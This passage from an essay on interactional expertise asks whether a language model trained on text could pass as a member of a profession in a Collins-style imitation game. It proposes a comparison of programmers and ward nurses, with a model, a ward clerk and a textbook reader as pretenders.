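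Collins and Thorne imagine a model that sits among gravitational-wave physicists and learns from their talk, as Collins did for 45 years. They say the model would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole, as Collins does. This weakens their argument, because Collins has passed as a gravitational-wave physicist without that apprenticeship. A model's lack of it is therefore no reason to expect the model to fail the same test.

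The evidence favours the view that text is enough for slang, common knowledge and everyday opinions, at least for groups that write a lot in public. There is much less evidence about small professions that talk mostly in person, and Collins may still be right about them. An organiser could test this by running the same game with two professions, such as programmers, who discuss their work a great deal online, and ward nurses, who discuss theirs mostly on the ward. Each game would need three pretenders: the model, someone who has spent years around the work without doing it (a ward clerk, for example), and someone who has read the textbooks.

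If the nurses caught the model but not the clerk, while the programmers accepted both, the natural conclusion would be that a model can learn the talk people type but not the talk they keep among themselves. If the model passed in both games and the judges caught the textbook reader in both, it would be very hard to maintain either that fluency needs socialisation or that the judges were poor. If the textbook reader also passed, the organiser would be in the same position as Colby with his random program, and would need harder questions before trying again.
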